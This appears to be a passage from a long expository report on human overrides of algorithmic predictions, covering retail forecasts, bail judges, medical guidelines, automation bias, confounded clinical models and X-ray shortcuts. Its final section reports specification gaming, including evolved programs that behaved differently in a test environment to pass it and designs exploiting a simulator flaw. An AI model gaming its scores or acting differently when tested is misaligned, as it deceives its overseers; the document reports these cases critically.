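The merchants cut the error by more than half on products with growing sales, where the algorithm was least accurate. This agrees with the 2020 experiment, and it makes sense if such products have too short a sales history for an algorithm to learn from. But only 521 of the products were in this group. Most of the financial gain came from the products that earned the most. The top tenth, ranked by gross margin in the previous year, accounted for two-thirds of the net gain, and the top fifth for nearly all of it. On some of the products that earned little,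 the merchants' changes reduced profits. (The higher error for low-margin products in the table could be due to chance.)

Among established products, the merchants changed forecasts almost as often for those with lower margins (79%) as for those with higher margins (82%), where the changes brought a gain. The chain could have kept the whole gain, and a little more, by letting them change only the forecasts for its most profitable products.

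### Sales forecasts

Sales forecasts largely avoid the problem of unseen outcomes. If a computer forecasts sales of 500 boxes and a planner changes it to 650, the company can later compare both forecasts with the number of boxes it sold. The main exception is a product that sells out, because then nobody knows how many more customers would have bought it.

Planners at four British-based companies adjusted 75% of more than 60,000 forecasts (Goodwin, 2007). In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, although this varied between datasets.

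Planners usually improved a forecast when they lowered it, especially if they lowered it a lot, but were more likely to make it worse when they raised it. A company could therefore get better forecasts by letting planners lower them freely and asking for evidence before they raise them, rather than accepting or forbidding all adjustments. Fildes and colleagues also found that correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate.

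Planners are supposed to add information the computer lacks, such as a coming promotion or the loss of a large customer. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners used such information effectively. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

This finding is less favorable to overrides than the 2025 retail experiment, but part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A count of products gives a cheap washer the same weight as the chain's best-selling part. At the spare-parts chain, the top tenth of products accounted for 62% of the gross margin, so merchants who improved those forecasts could raise profits even if they made many other forecasts worse. Kesavan and colleagues warn that better forecasts don't necessarily lead to higher profits.

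### Doctors and a stroke guideline

The hospital evidence is about a printed rule rather than a computer model, but doctors can override it in the same way. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can let blood clots form and cause a stroke. Blood thinners prevent many of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding, so guidelines recommend them for patients whose risk of stroke is high enough.

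A doctor has good reason to depart from the guideline if her patient will benefit from the drug much more or much less than most patients. In a 2021 paper, Abaluck and colleagues tested whether such differences could explain doctors' departures. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, the paper found that the differences the researchers could measure did not justify most departures, and that many doctors chose no better than at random.

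"Could measure" is an important limit because a doctor may know that a patient often falls or forgets his pills when neither fact is in the data. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients. Carelessness toward strangers is evidently not the only reason doctors depart from guidelines. They may know when a guideline doesn't apply, or they may be overconfident about their own families too.

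### Where overrides helped

How often people override an algorithm is weak evidence of whether they should. The merchants who raised profits in the 2025 experiment changed about four in five forecasts, while bail judges overrode a far smaller share of recommendations. The stronger and weaker judges overrode about equally often. Hiring managers who made more exceptions did worse, but that could be because few managers had anything useful to add, in which case each further exception would do more harm.

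What people knew helps explain the successful overrides. Merchants helped most where a product had growing sales. The stronger judges seem to have drawn on facts that were not in the risk score, and so do the child-maltreatment hotline workers who resisted wrong scores. None of this suggests that people can beat an algorithm by thinking harder about the same facts. In the bail study, models of both groups of judges did slightly worse than the algorithm when using the same facts.

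Having extra information wasn't enough, however. Both groups of judges read the same kind of report, but only the stronger group gained from it. Planners also have information that the computer lacks, and mostly they don't seem to use it well. A rule that allowed an override whenever someone knew something extra would therefore have allowed most of the bad overrides as well as the good ones.

### Were they trying to do something else?

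An override that looks like a mistake may have served a purpose that the researchers didn't measure. Such a purpose would rarely justify an override in the bail study, because the law directs judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have priorities of their own, so Angelova and colleagues tested several.

Some judges may care about violent crime but little about missed court dates. The researchers repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only arrests for violence, and found a similar pattern each time. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

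A willingness to give up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally doesn't explain why some judges did badly. About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct, but these judges also tended to be more accurate than the algorithm.

Judges may also go easier on certain people, such as the young. The defendants released by such a judge would have a high misconduct rate overall, but she could still choose well within each age group. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. These comparisons don't rule out leniency for other reasons, such as a wish to keep parents with their children.

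There is direct evidence that judges respond to something besides risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual habits, and misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined bail cases, only some of which came with an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that it protected judges from some of the consequences of a mistake, because they could point to the algorithm if something went wrong.

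The objection is partly right about motives. Some judges seem to detain people to protect themselves, and this counts as poor prediction in an analysis of accuracy. These overrides still aren't worth keeping, because they benefit neither the public nor the defendant. But when a judge departs from a score because law or fairness requires it, that reason can't be assessed with accuracy figures.

In companies, the objection is strongest where researchers measure something other than what the company wants. A planner may deliberately forecast too high because an empty shelf costs more than a full warehouse, and comparing that forecast with actual sales will make a sensible decision look like an error. A hiring manager may override the algorithm to get somebody who can start on Monday. The objection applies less to the retail experiments because they measured profit itself.

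It is hardest to dismiss in the case of doctors. A patient with atrial fibrillation may fear bleeding more than a stroke, or refuse a drug that he would have to take for life. If his doctor respects his choice, the records will show a departure from the guideline with no medical justification.

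## Why do people override too often, and sometimes too rarely?

Unmeasured goals may explain some overrides at work, but they can't explain bad overrides in experiments that pay people only for accuracy. A general dislike of algorithms doesn't explain them either. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 403 people to rank an American state by its number of airline passengers and to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose a statistical model's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose the model's over their own.

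In another of their experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate and could then revise their guess. The second estimate was 163 pounds for everyone. People who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for people who thought it came from other participants.

### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

None of these people had seen the algorithm make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people respond after seeing one. In the first of five experiments, 361 people predicted how MBA students had ranked in their class, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

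The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answers, the second saw the model's forecasts and the correct answers, the third saw both sets of forecasts, and the fourth had no practice. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for the next ten students, knowing that they would earn $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

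People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments, so those who turned it down could expect a smaller bonus.

The group that saw only the model's mistakes had some excuse, because they had nothing to compare them with, but the group that saw both sets of forecasts had none. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route will usually dismiss the mistake, but may stop trusting a navigation system that makes it.

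People's beliefs about algorithms may add to the problem. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that participants in earlier experiments thought algorithms were better at weighing facts consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and detecting exceptions. Someone who believes this is likely to assume that a strange output means the algorithm has missed an exception. In a new experiment, the researchers told people that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, but about three-quarters did when they could make limited changes.

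A mistake can sway people's later decisions even if the algorithm didn't make it. An alarming arrest made the bail judges described earlier stricter for a few shifts.

### The feedback trap

Overriding an algorithm can hide the evidence that would otherwise correct a person's mistaken distrust of it. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*, de Véricourt and Gurkan model a person who supervises a machine over many cases and learns whether it was right only when she decides to act, for example by ordering a biopsy.

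Suppose an algorithm recommends biopsies for some patients whom the doctor believes to be healthy. She thinks a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of cancer is at least 10%. She also thinks that the algorithm is equally likely to be good or poor, and that 20% of these patients have cancer if it is good and 2% if it is poor. In fact it is good. The table shows one possible sequence of cases, with invented figures.

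| Patient | Her estimate that the algorithm is good | Her estimate of the chance of cancer | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 11.0% | Biopsy | Healthy |
| Second | 45% | 10.1% | Biopsy | Healthy |
| Third | 40% | 9.2% | Override | Unknown |
| All later ones | 40% | 9.2% | Override | Unknown |

Each healthy result is slightly more likely if the algorithm is poor, so she is right to lower her opinion of it. After the second, her estimate of the chance of cancer falls below her threshold, and she stops ordering these biopsies. She then gets no more results that could change her mind, and one in five of the patients she sends home has cancer. Even with a good algorithm, the first two patients will both be healthy 64% of the time.

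A real doctor might hear months later that a patient she sent home had cancer, which would weaken the trap. De Véricourt and Gurkan also find milder versions of the trap. A supervisor may stay unsure forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. She may also become wrongly convinced that the machine is better than she is.

### Overriding to look skilled

A worker may also override an algorithm she expects to be right, because following it could make her look unnecessary. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) analyzes a worker who wants her employer to think she is skilled. The employer sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's prediction and eventually the outcome, but only the worker knows how skilled she is. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and unskilled workers are less accurate.

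The employer would get the best predictions if unskilled workers always copied the algorithm and skilled workers always used their own judgment. But then only skilled workers would override it, so any override, even a mistaken one, would prove that the worker was skilled. Unskilled workers would therefore have a reason to start overriding too.

As more unskilled workers override the algorithm, an override becomes less impressive, and a mistaken one starts to look like a sign of low skill. Suppose there are equal numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and that unskilled workers are right 60% of the time, the algorithm 70% and skilled workers 90%. With these figures, Weitzner's model predicts that unskilled workers override the algorithm in about 78% of their disagreements with it, although they are right in only 39% of them. Their accuracy is then about 62%, compared with the 70% they would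 get by copying the algorithm.

Skilled workers have the same motive to override, but it does no harm because they are right in 79% of their disagreements with the algorithm. The model also predicts that unskilled workers will override more when the algorithm is less accurate, because a bluff is then more likely to succeed.

There is some evidence that following an algorithm can damage a person's reputation. Weitzner cites a 2013 study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerized recommendations. But the study does not show that workers override algorithms to protect their reputations, and concern for reputation can also lead people to follow an algorithm. Albright's study of bail suggests that judges became more lenient when they could point to a lenient recommendation if something went wrong. A worker has a reason to override if the boss is looking for talent, but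 may be safer following the algorithm if the boss is looking for someone to blame.

### Experience helps and hurts

In the baseball experiment described earlier (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), people who knew a lot about the sport used a helpful rule less and did worse than people who knew little. Logg and colleagues found something similar when they compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Both groups made forecasts, saw advice and could then revise their answers. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether from an algorithm or from people. When the advice came from an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

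The accuracy result is based on only three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions in response to a cyberattack, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. The evidence that the professionals ignored advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were wrong to do so.

Allen and Choudhury give a fuller picture of the effects of experience in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*. They studied 154 computer support workers at a large Indian technology company. A new tool searched about 7,000 sets of instructions for matches to each request for help, then carried out the set the worker selected. Its first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this. Most workers solved slightly different versions of the same four problems with the tool and by hand.

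Only workers with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than by hand. The most experienced did about as well either way, and the least experienced did worse with the tool. These two groups often rejected correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. The least experienced tended to give up on the harder problems, which suggests that they could not tell whether the tool was right, whereas the most experienced gave up on problems no harder than the ones they attempted.

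In interviews, senior workers said they knew how the company's systems were connected and felt responsible if a fix brought down an important server. One worker with 13 years of experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script." Allen and Choudhury treat their evidence about these reasons as exploratory.

Some of this caution may have been sensible. The study counted the problems that workers solved, but a wrong fix can do more damage than a right one does good. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, running them unchecked is worthwhile only if a wrong fix does less than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. However, workers could inspect and change the settings before running a fix. Senior workers often declined to use the tool, even though they solved more of the problems they attempted with it than less experienced workers did.

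Experience doesn't always make people reject advice. In Leli and Filskov's study, the experienced clinicians were the ones who followed the rule more often.

### Do explanations help?

One possible remedy is to have the algorithm explain its answers. An explanation can persuade a doctor to accept a right answer she would otherwise have rejected, but it can also persuade her to accept a wrong one.

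You can't tell from an increase in accuracy which of these happened. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a doctor who rejected the algorithm's answer in every disagreement would get 800 answers right. If explanations persuaded her to accept it in a random half of the disagreements, she would get 850 right. She would make half as many mistaken overrides without getting any better at recognizing the algorithm's errors.

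*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that physicians who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were about 12 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and about 7 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer. The explanations evidently did more good than harm, but average accuracy could rise because physicians accepted more of the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

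Two results described earlier are also inconclusive. The doctors in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) did not outscore the model, so there was no sign that its written comparisons helped them spot its mistakes. The gain that Berger and colleagues (2026) found when people had both explanations and feedback could be due to chance.

Explanations can reduce mistaken overrides, but there is little evidence that they do so without also reducing correct ones. Explanations should help more when people can check them, as they can check a path through a maze. An explanation that merely sounds reasonable can make a wrong answer more convincing.

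### When people stop checking

People who prefer algorithms can still give their estimates too little weight. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward an algorithm's estimate, which was based on the guesses of 314 people. They would have been more accurate on average if they had adopted it completely.

Automation bias is more likely when checking takes effort. Suppose checking a recommendation always reveals the right answer, but the effort is worthwhile to a worker only if the recommendation has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, she should check every recommendation, and all her decisions will be right. If a better AI is wrong only 5% of the time, checking is no longer worth the effort, and 5% of her decisions will be wrong. She is less accurate with the better AI, even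 though she is acting sensibly. Her employer may also prefer this result if it pays for her time.

Dell'Acqua makes this argument with a more general model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tests it on 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates had enough mathematical ability to be interviewed. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three kinds of AI, and those with AI were told how accurate it was. Twelve of the applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The table gives adjusted averages, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

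| Help | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| AI that is right over 99% of the time | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, but the evidence that they made better decisions is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger on a finer scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, but it was only borderline statistically significant.

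Recruiters also rejected correct recommendations, so inattention was not the only problem. Those with the AI that was 85% accurate rejected 26% of its recommendations, though only about 15% were wrong. Even if they had caught every error, at least 11 of every 100 decisions would have been mistaken overrides. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time. Experienced recruiters gained 11 points from the nearly perfect AI, compared with 17 for others, apparently because they were more inclined to rely on their own judgment.

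### Judging an output by how it looks

People who reject outputs that look wrong and accept those that look right can override both too often and too rarely, as the recruiters may have done. Suppose an algorithm gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones look odd to a reviewer. If the reviewer rejects only the odd-looking answers, they will reject 90 right answers and accept 70 wrong ones. This hypothetical pattern resembles the results of *Misplaced Trust*, whose participants rejected abnormal errors more often than normal ones.

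If the reviewer rejects everything that looks odd, she overrides 120 answers. She corrects 30 errors and spoils 90 right answers, so three-quarters of her overrides are mistakes. She also accepts 70 errors because they look normal. Researchers would say she had algorithm aversion if they studied her overrides, and automation bias if they studied the errors she missed.

Telling her to trust the algorithm more would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. If she rejected only half of the odd-looking answers, she would reject 45 right answers instead of 90, but she would accept 85 wrong ones instead of 70. Telling her to be more suspicious would make her start rejecting answers that look normal, and only 8% of those are wrong.

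Errors that match a reviewer's expectations are the hardest to catch. The pathologists described earlier became more confident when AI advice agreed with their mistaken first judgments, so they had less reason to look again. To reject fewer correct results and accept fewer wrong ones, a reviewer needs evidence of error besides her own surprise.

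## When is the surprising finding wrong, or right but misused?

A reviewer can often find such evidence by asking how the model learned a surprising pattern. The pattern may be a coincidence or hold only in the hospitals that supplied the records. It may also be true but still a bad guide to the decision, as the asthma pattern was.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried several kinds of model on pneumonia records. They hoped to run a clinical trial in which a model would help decide which patients to treat at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose layers of calculation are hard for people to follow. Caruana and colleagues report that on one set of records the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

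A less accurate program learned rules that people could read, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma get intensive care, and they probably also notice trouble with their breathing and seek help sooner.

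The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have removed it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead, because they could correct its asthma weight by hand.

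### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A model trained on past records can estimate how often patients die under current care, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how often patients would die if sent home. These invented figures show how much the two rates can differ.

| Patients | Die under current care | Would die if treated at home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 8% | 25% |
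| Without asthma | 11% | 14% |

A model that predicts the first column perfectly will rate the asthmatic patients as safer, so anyone following it would send them home first. But sending 100 of them home would cause 17 extra deaths, compared with 3 for 100 of the other patients. More records of the same kind would make the model's estimate of the 8% more precise but no closer to the 25%.

The hospital might look for asthmatic patients who did go home. Suppose doctors sent home the 50 mildest cases out of 1,000, and 2 of them died (4%), compared with 78 of the 950 in intensive care (8%). Staying at home would look twice as safe, but the severity of the illness affected both where patients were treated and whether they died. Confounding is a misleading association between two things that arises because a third affects both.

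Sometimes the records contain no exceptions. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives the example of a hospital where every patient with certain kinds of heart disease gets a daily aspirin. If the staff never miss a dose, the hospital's records can't show what happens to such patients when they don't get aspirin.

A held-out test will not catch the problem, because the held-out patients also received the usual care. A randomized trial could, but sending asthmatic patients home at random would be unethical. In practice, someone who knows how the hospital treats these patients has to recognize that the model's estimate depends on that treatment.

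A trial, where one is possible, can show that acting on a good prediction doesn't help. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, an article on AI in women's health, cites a trial that used CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer. Detecting a rise earlier allowed doctors to start chemotherapy earlier, but this did not improve overall survival.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. People with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant might fall below that threshold. Suppose 9% of them would survive with the treatment and 2% without it. Once the hospital stops offering it to them, only 2% survive, and the new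 records seem to confirm that these patients were hopeless. If better machines later raise survival with ECMO to 20%, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer gives these patients the treatment.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call this problem a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Even testing the model on new patients would not reveal it, because the model's pessimistic predictions would be correct.

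### A model that doctors can read and edit

When Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia records about two decades later, they fitted the additive model described in the opening section. It calculates a patient's risk score as

baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An expert can view each of the model's 56 terms as a graph or a colored map. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall.

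The graphs showed that a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk. The conference abstract lists heart disease as well. The 1990s team had missed these patterns because its rule-learning program had not produced rules about them. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get more care and get it earlier. They proposed investigating the patterns before removing or redrawing the terms.

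In a later analysis of the pneumonia records, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. The model multiplies these reductions together. If a patient with none of the three conditions has an 11% risk of death, the model predicts about 5% for an otherwise similar patient with all three, although a doctor would worry more about the second patient.

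Deleting the asthma term gives an asthmatic patient the same score as a similar patient without asthma. That score is still too low if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. Redrawing the term can raise the score, but the records don't show how much higher it should be, so doctors have to estimate that from their own knowledge. Caruana and colleagues report no trial of an edited model, so they have not measured how much the edit would help patients.

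According to the conference abstract, leaving asthma out of the data before fitting the model does not solve the problem. The model could then learn part of the pattern from other facts that often go with asthma, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to find. The abstract recommends keeping asthma in the data and editing what the model learns from it.

### Treatment that starts at a round number

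Lengerich and colleagues searched systematically for similar patterns. They reasoned that the danger from an illness should rise smoothly as it gets worse, so if the death rate suddenly jumps or falls at a round number, doctors may be starting a treatment there. They fitted readable models to the pneumonia records and to three sets of intensive-care records from a single hospital, which together cover about 128,000 hospital stays over three decades.

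One example is blood sodium, which is normally between 135 and 145 units. In all three sets of intensive-care records, the risk of death rose once sodium passed 145, as doctors would expect, but began to fall at 150. Patients with levels above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, after the model allowed for the other recorded facts. In the most recent records, which include treatments, staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients with levels above 150.

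Creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. In the most recent records, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per deciliter, and fell sharply at higher levels. Use of machines that continuously filter the blood rose steeply at 3 and again at 6.

A hospital that used these models to decide who needs treatment might stop treating the patients whom treatment was saving. But if it dismissed the patterns as errors, it could miss a chance to help other patients. If treatment explains why patients with very high creatinine do better, some patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from it too. Lengerich and colleagues caution that proving this would take prospective studies, and that some of the apparent jumps may only reflect too few patients at certain levels.

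Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for its intended use. He has worked on such models since the 1990s, but this is his impression, not a count.

### Models that recognize the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one in neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others.

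A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861. The trained network did much worse when tested on each hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, because knowing the hospital no longer helped.

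A neural network trained to identify where an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To check that the networks were using this information, the researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two.

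| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did about equally well in both tests when the hospital gave no clue to the diagnosis. When the hospital was a strong clue, the held-out score rose but the Indiana score did not. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance. The gap between the last two columns is much clearer when the rates are unequal.

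This shortcut therefore raises a model's score on a held-out test, but testing the model at another hospital can expose it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* likewise found that models for detecting COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

Even a test at another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then do well on any hospital's records but miss a collapsed lung in someone who has just arrived in the emergency department. Researchers would have to test the network on untreated patients to catch this.

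### Cost in place of health

Sometimes a model predicts its target well, but the target is wrong. A proxy outcome is a measurable quantity that an algorithm is trained to predict in place of what people care about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as visits from dedicated nurses. The program was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care.

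The algorithm predicted costs well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 the following year and white patients $34,059. Anyone testing the predictions against actual costs would have found little sign of bias. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

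The reason is that health systems spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, perhaps because many Black patients had more trouble getting to a doctor or less trust in the health system. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the selection line with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups near the line were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

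A held-out test won't reveal this fault if it measures the same proxy. Comparing the scores with a direct measure of what people care about can, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illnesses, blood pressure and laboratory results. They also trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted chronic conditions, compared with 14.1% when it predicted cost.

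Doctors had a chance to correct the original algorithm, because it referred patients with above-average scores to their own doctors, who saw details of each case and could consider enrolling them in the program. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The doctors' discretion evidently did little to correct the fault, though the comparison doesn't isolate their judgment because other administrative factors also affected enrollment.

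When the researchers told the manufacturer, it confirmed the result in its own records of 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined health with cost. This reduced the bias, measured as the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients at the same scores, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

### Patterns that arise by chance

Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 10,000 facts about patients predicts death, and counts a result as significant if it would occur by chance only 1% of the time. If all 10,000 facts are useless, about 100 will still look significant. If the tests are independent, the number will usually be between 80 and 120.

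If the data also include 50 facts that really do predict death, and the test detects 80% of them, the researcher has 140 significant results, of which 40 are real and 100 are false. Each useless fact had only a 1% chance of passing the test, yet 71% of the significant results are false.

Held-out tests were designed to catch this failure. If the researcher tests the 140 results again on new patients, at the same significance level, about one of the false ones and 32 of the real ones will pass, so only about 3% of the remaining results will be false. But this works only if the held-out patients played no part in the search. A researcher who tries all 10,000 facts on the held-out patients and reports the best ones will again get about 100 false results.

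The pneumonia model contains some possible examples. Its graph for age shows a jump in risk at 67, another at 86 and a drop above 100. Caruana and colleagues think the jump at 67 may be real, because many Americans retire and change their health insurance at around 65. They think the drop above 100 is probably false, because the records contain very few patients aged 95 or older. They can't tell whether the jump at 86 is real, and suggest fitting the model to another sample to see if it appears again.

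A surprising pattern deserves more suspicion here than one with a known cause, because it is more likely to have come from the large pool of useless candidates. Checking it against a second sample is easy, and will usually settle the question better than arguing about whether the pattern makes sense.

### When conditions change

A pattern can also be real when a researcher finds it but later disappear. Lengerich and colleagues saw this in the three sets of intensive-care records. In the oldest set, the risk of death rose sharply as blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, went from 20 to 35 milligrams per deciliter. By the 2010s most of this rise had disappeared, probably because treatment had improved. Sudden increases in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had also smoothed out, though one at 80 remained.

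A hospital that still used a model fitted to the oldest records would overestimate the danger of raised blood urea nitrogen. A held-out test on patients from the same years would not have revealed this error. Testing the model on later patients can catch such a change, but only after it has happened, so the hospital has to keep testing. In another study, Caruana and colleagues trained a model of hospital readmissions on patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on patients from 2013. That is a stricter test than holding out patients at random, but results from a single later year are weak evidence of how well the model will work over the next decade.

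A change in record-keeping can have the same effect as a change in medicine. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, which meant that staff hadn't measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If the hospitals began to record normal heart rates, the model would score most patients using a part of the graph with no data behind it. Someone who looks at the graph can see this problem before it causes errors.

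### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Computer searches for designs can fail by finding a flaw in how people score the designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from programs that imitate evolution by making random changes to many candidate designs, keeping those with the best scores and repeating.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used such a program to design the control software for brakes that stop planes as they land on an aircraft carrier. He expected the search to be slow, but it almost immediately found nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. Feldt was suspicious and checked the search program but found no errors. He then found that the simulator sometimes recorded very large forces as zero because they exceeded the biggest number it could store. The designs applied enormous force and got perfect scores for gentle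 braking.

More simulated landings, even held-out ones, would not have exposed the flaw, because the same faulty simulator would have scored them. Feldt's surprise led him to look for the cause. An independent calculation of the forces or a physical test would also have revealed the flaw.

Another example in the collection shows how a search can defeat a test. Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves with occasional mutations. To keep them from copying faster, he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants stopped copying when they received them, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. Ofria solved the problem only when he tracked how fast the programs copied themselves in their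 normal environment.

Fixing a score may take several attempts. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump, so he scored them by how high their center of gravity rose. Some got high scores just by being tall. He changed the score to measure how far the lowest block got from the ground, and some creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as well. When he watched them, he saw tall poles toppling over and swinging their feet into the air.

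In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for stable arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists abandoned the collaboration.

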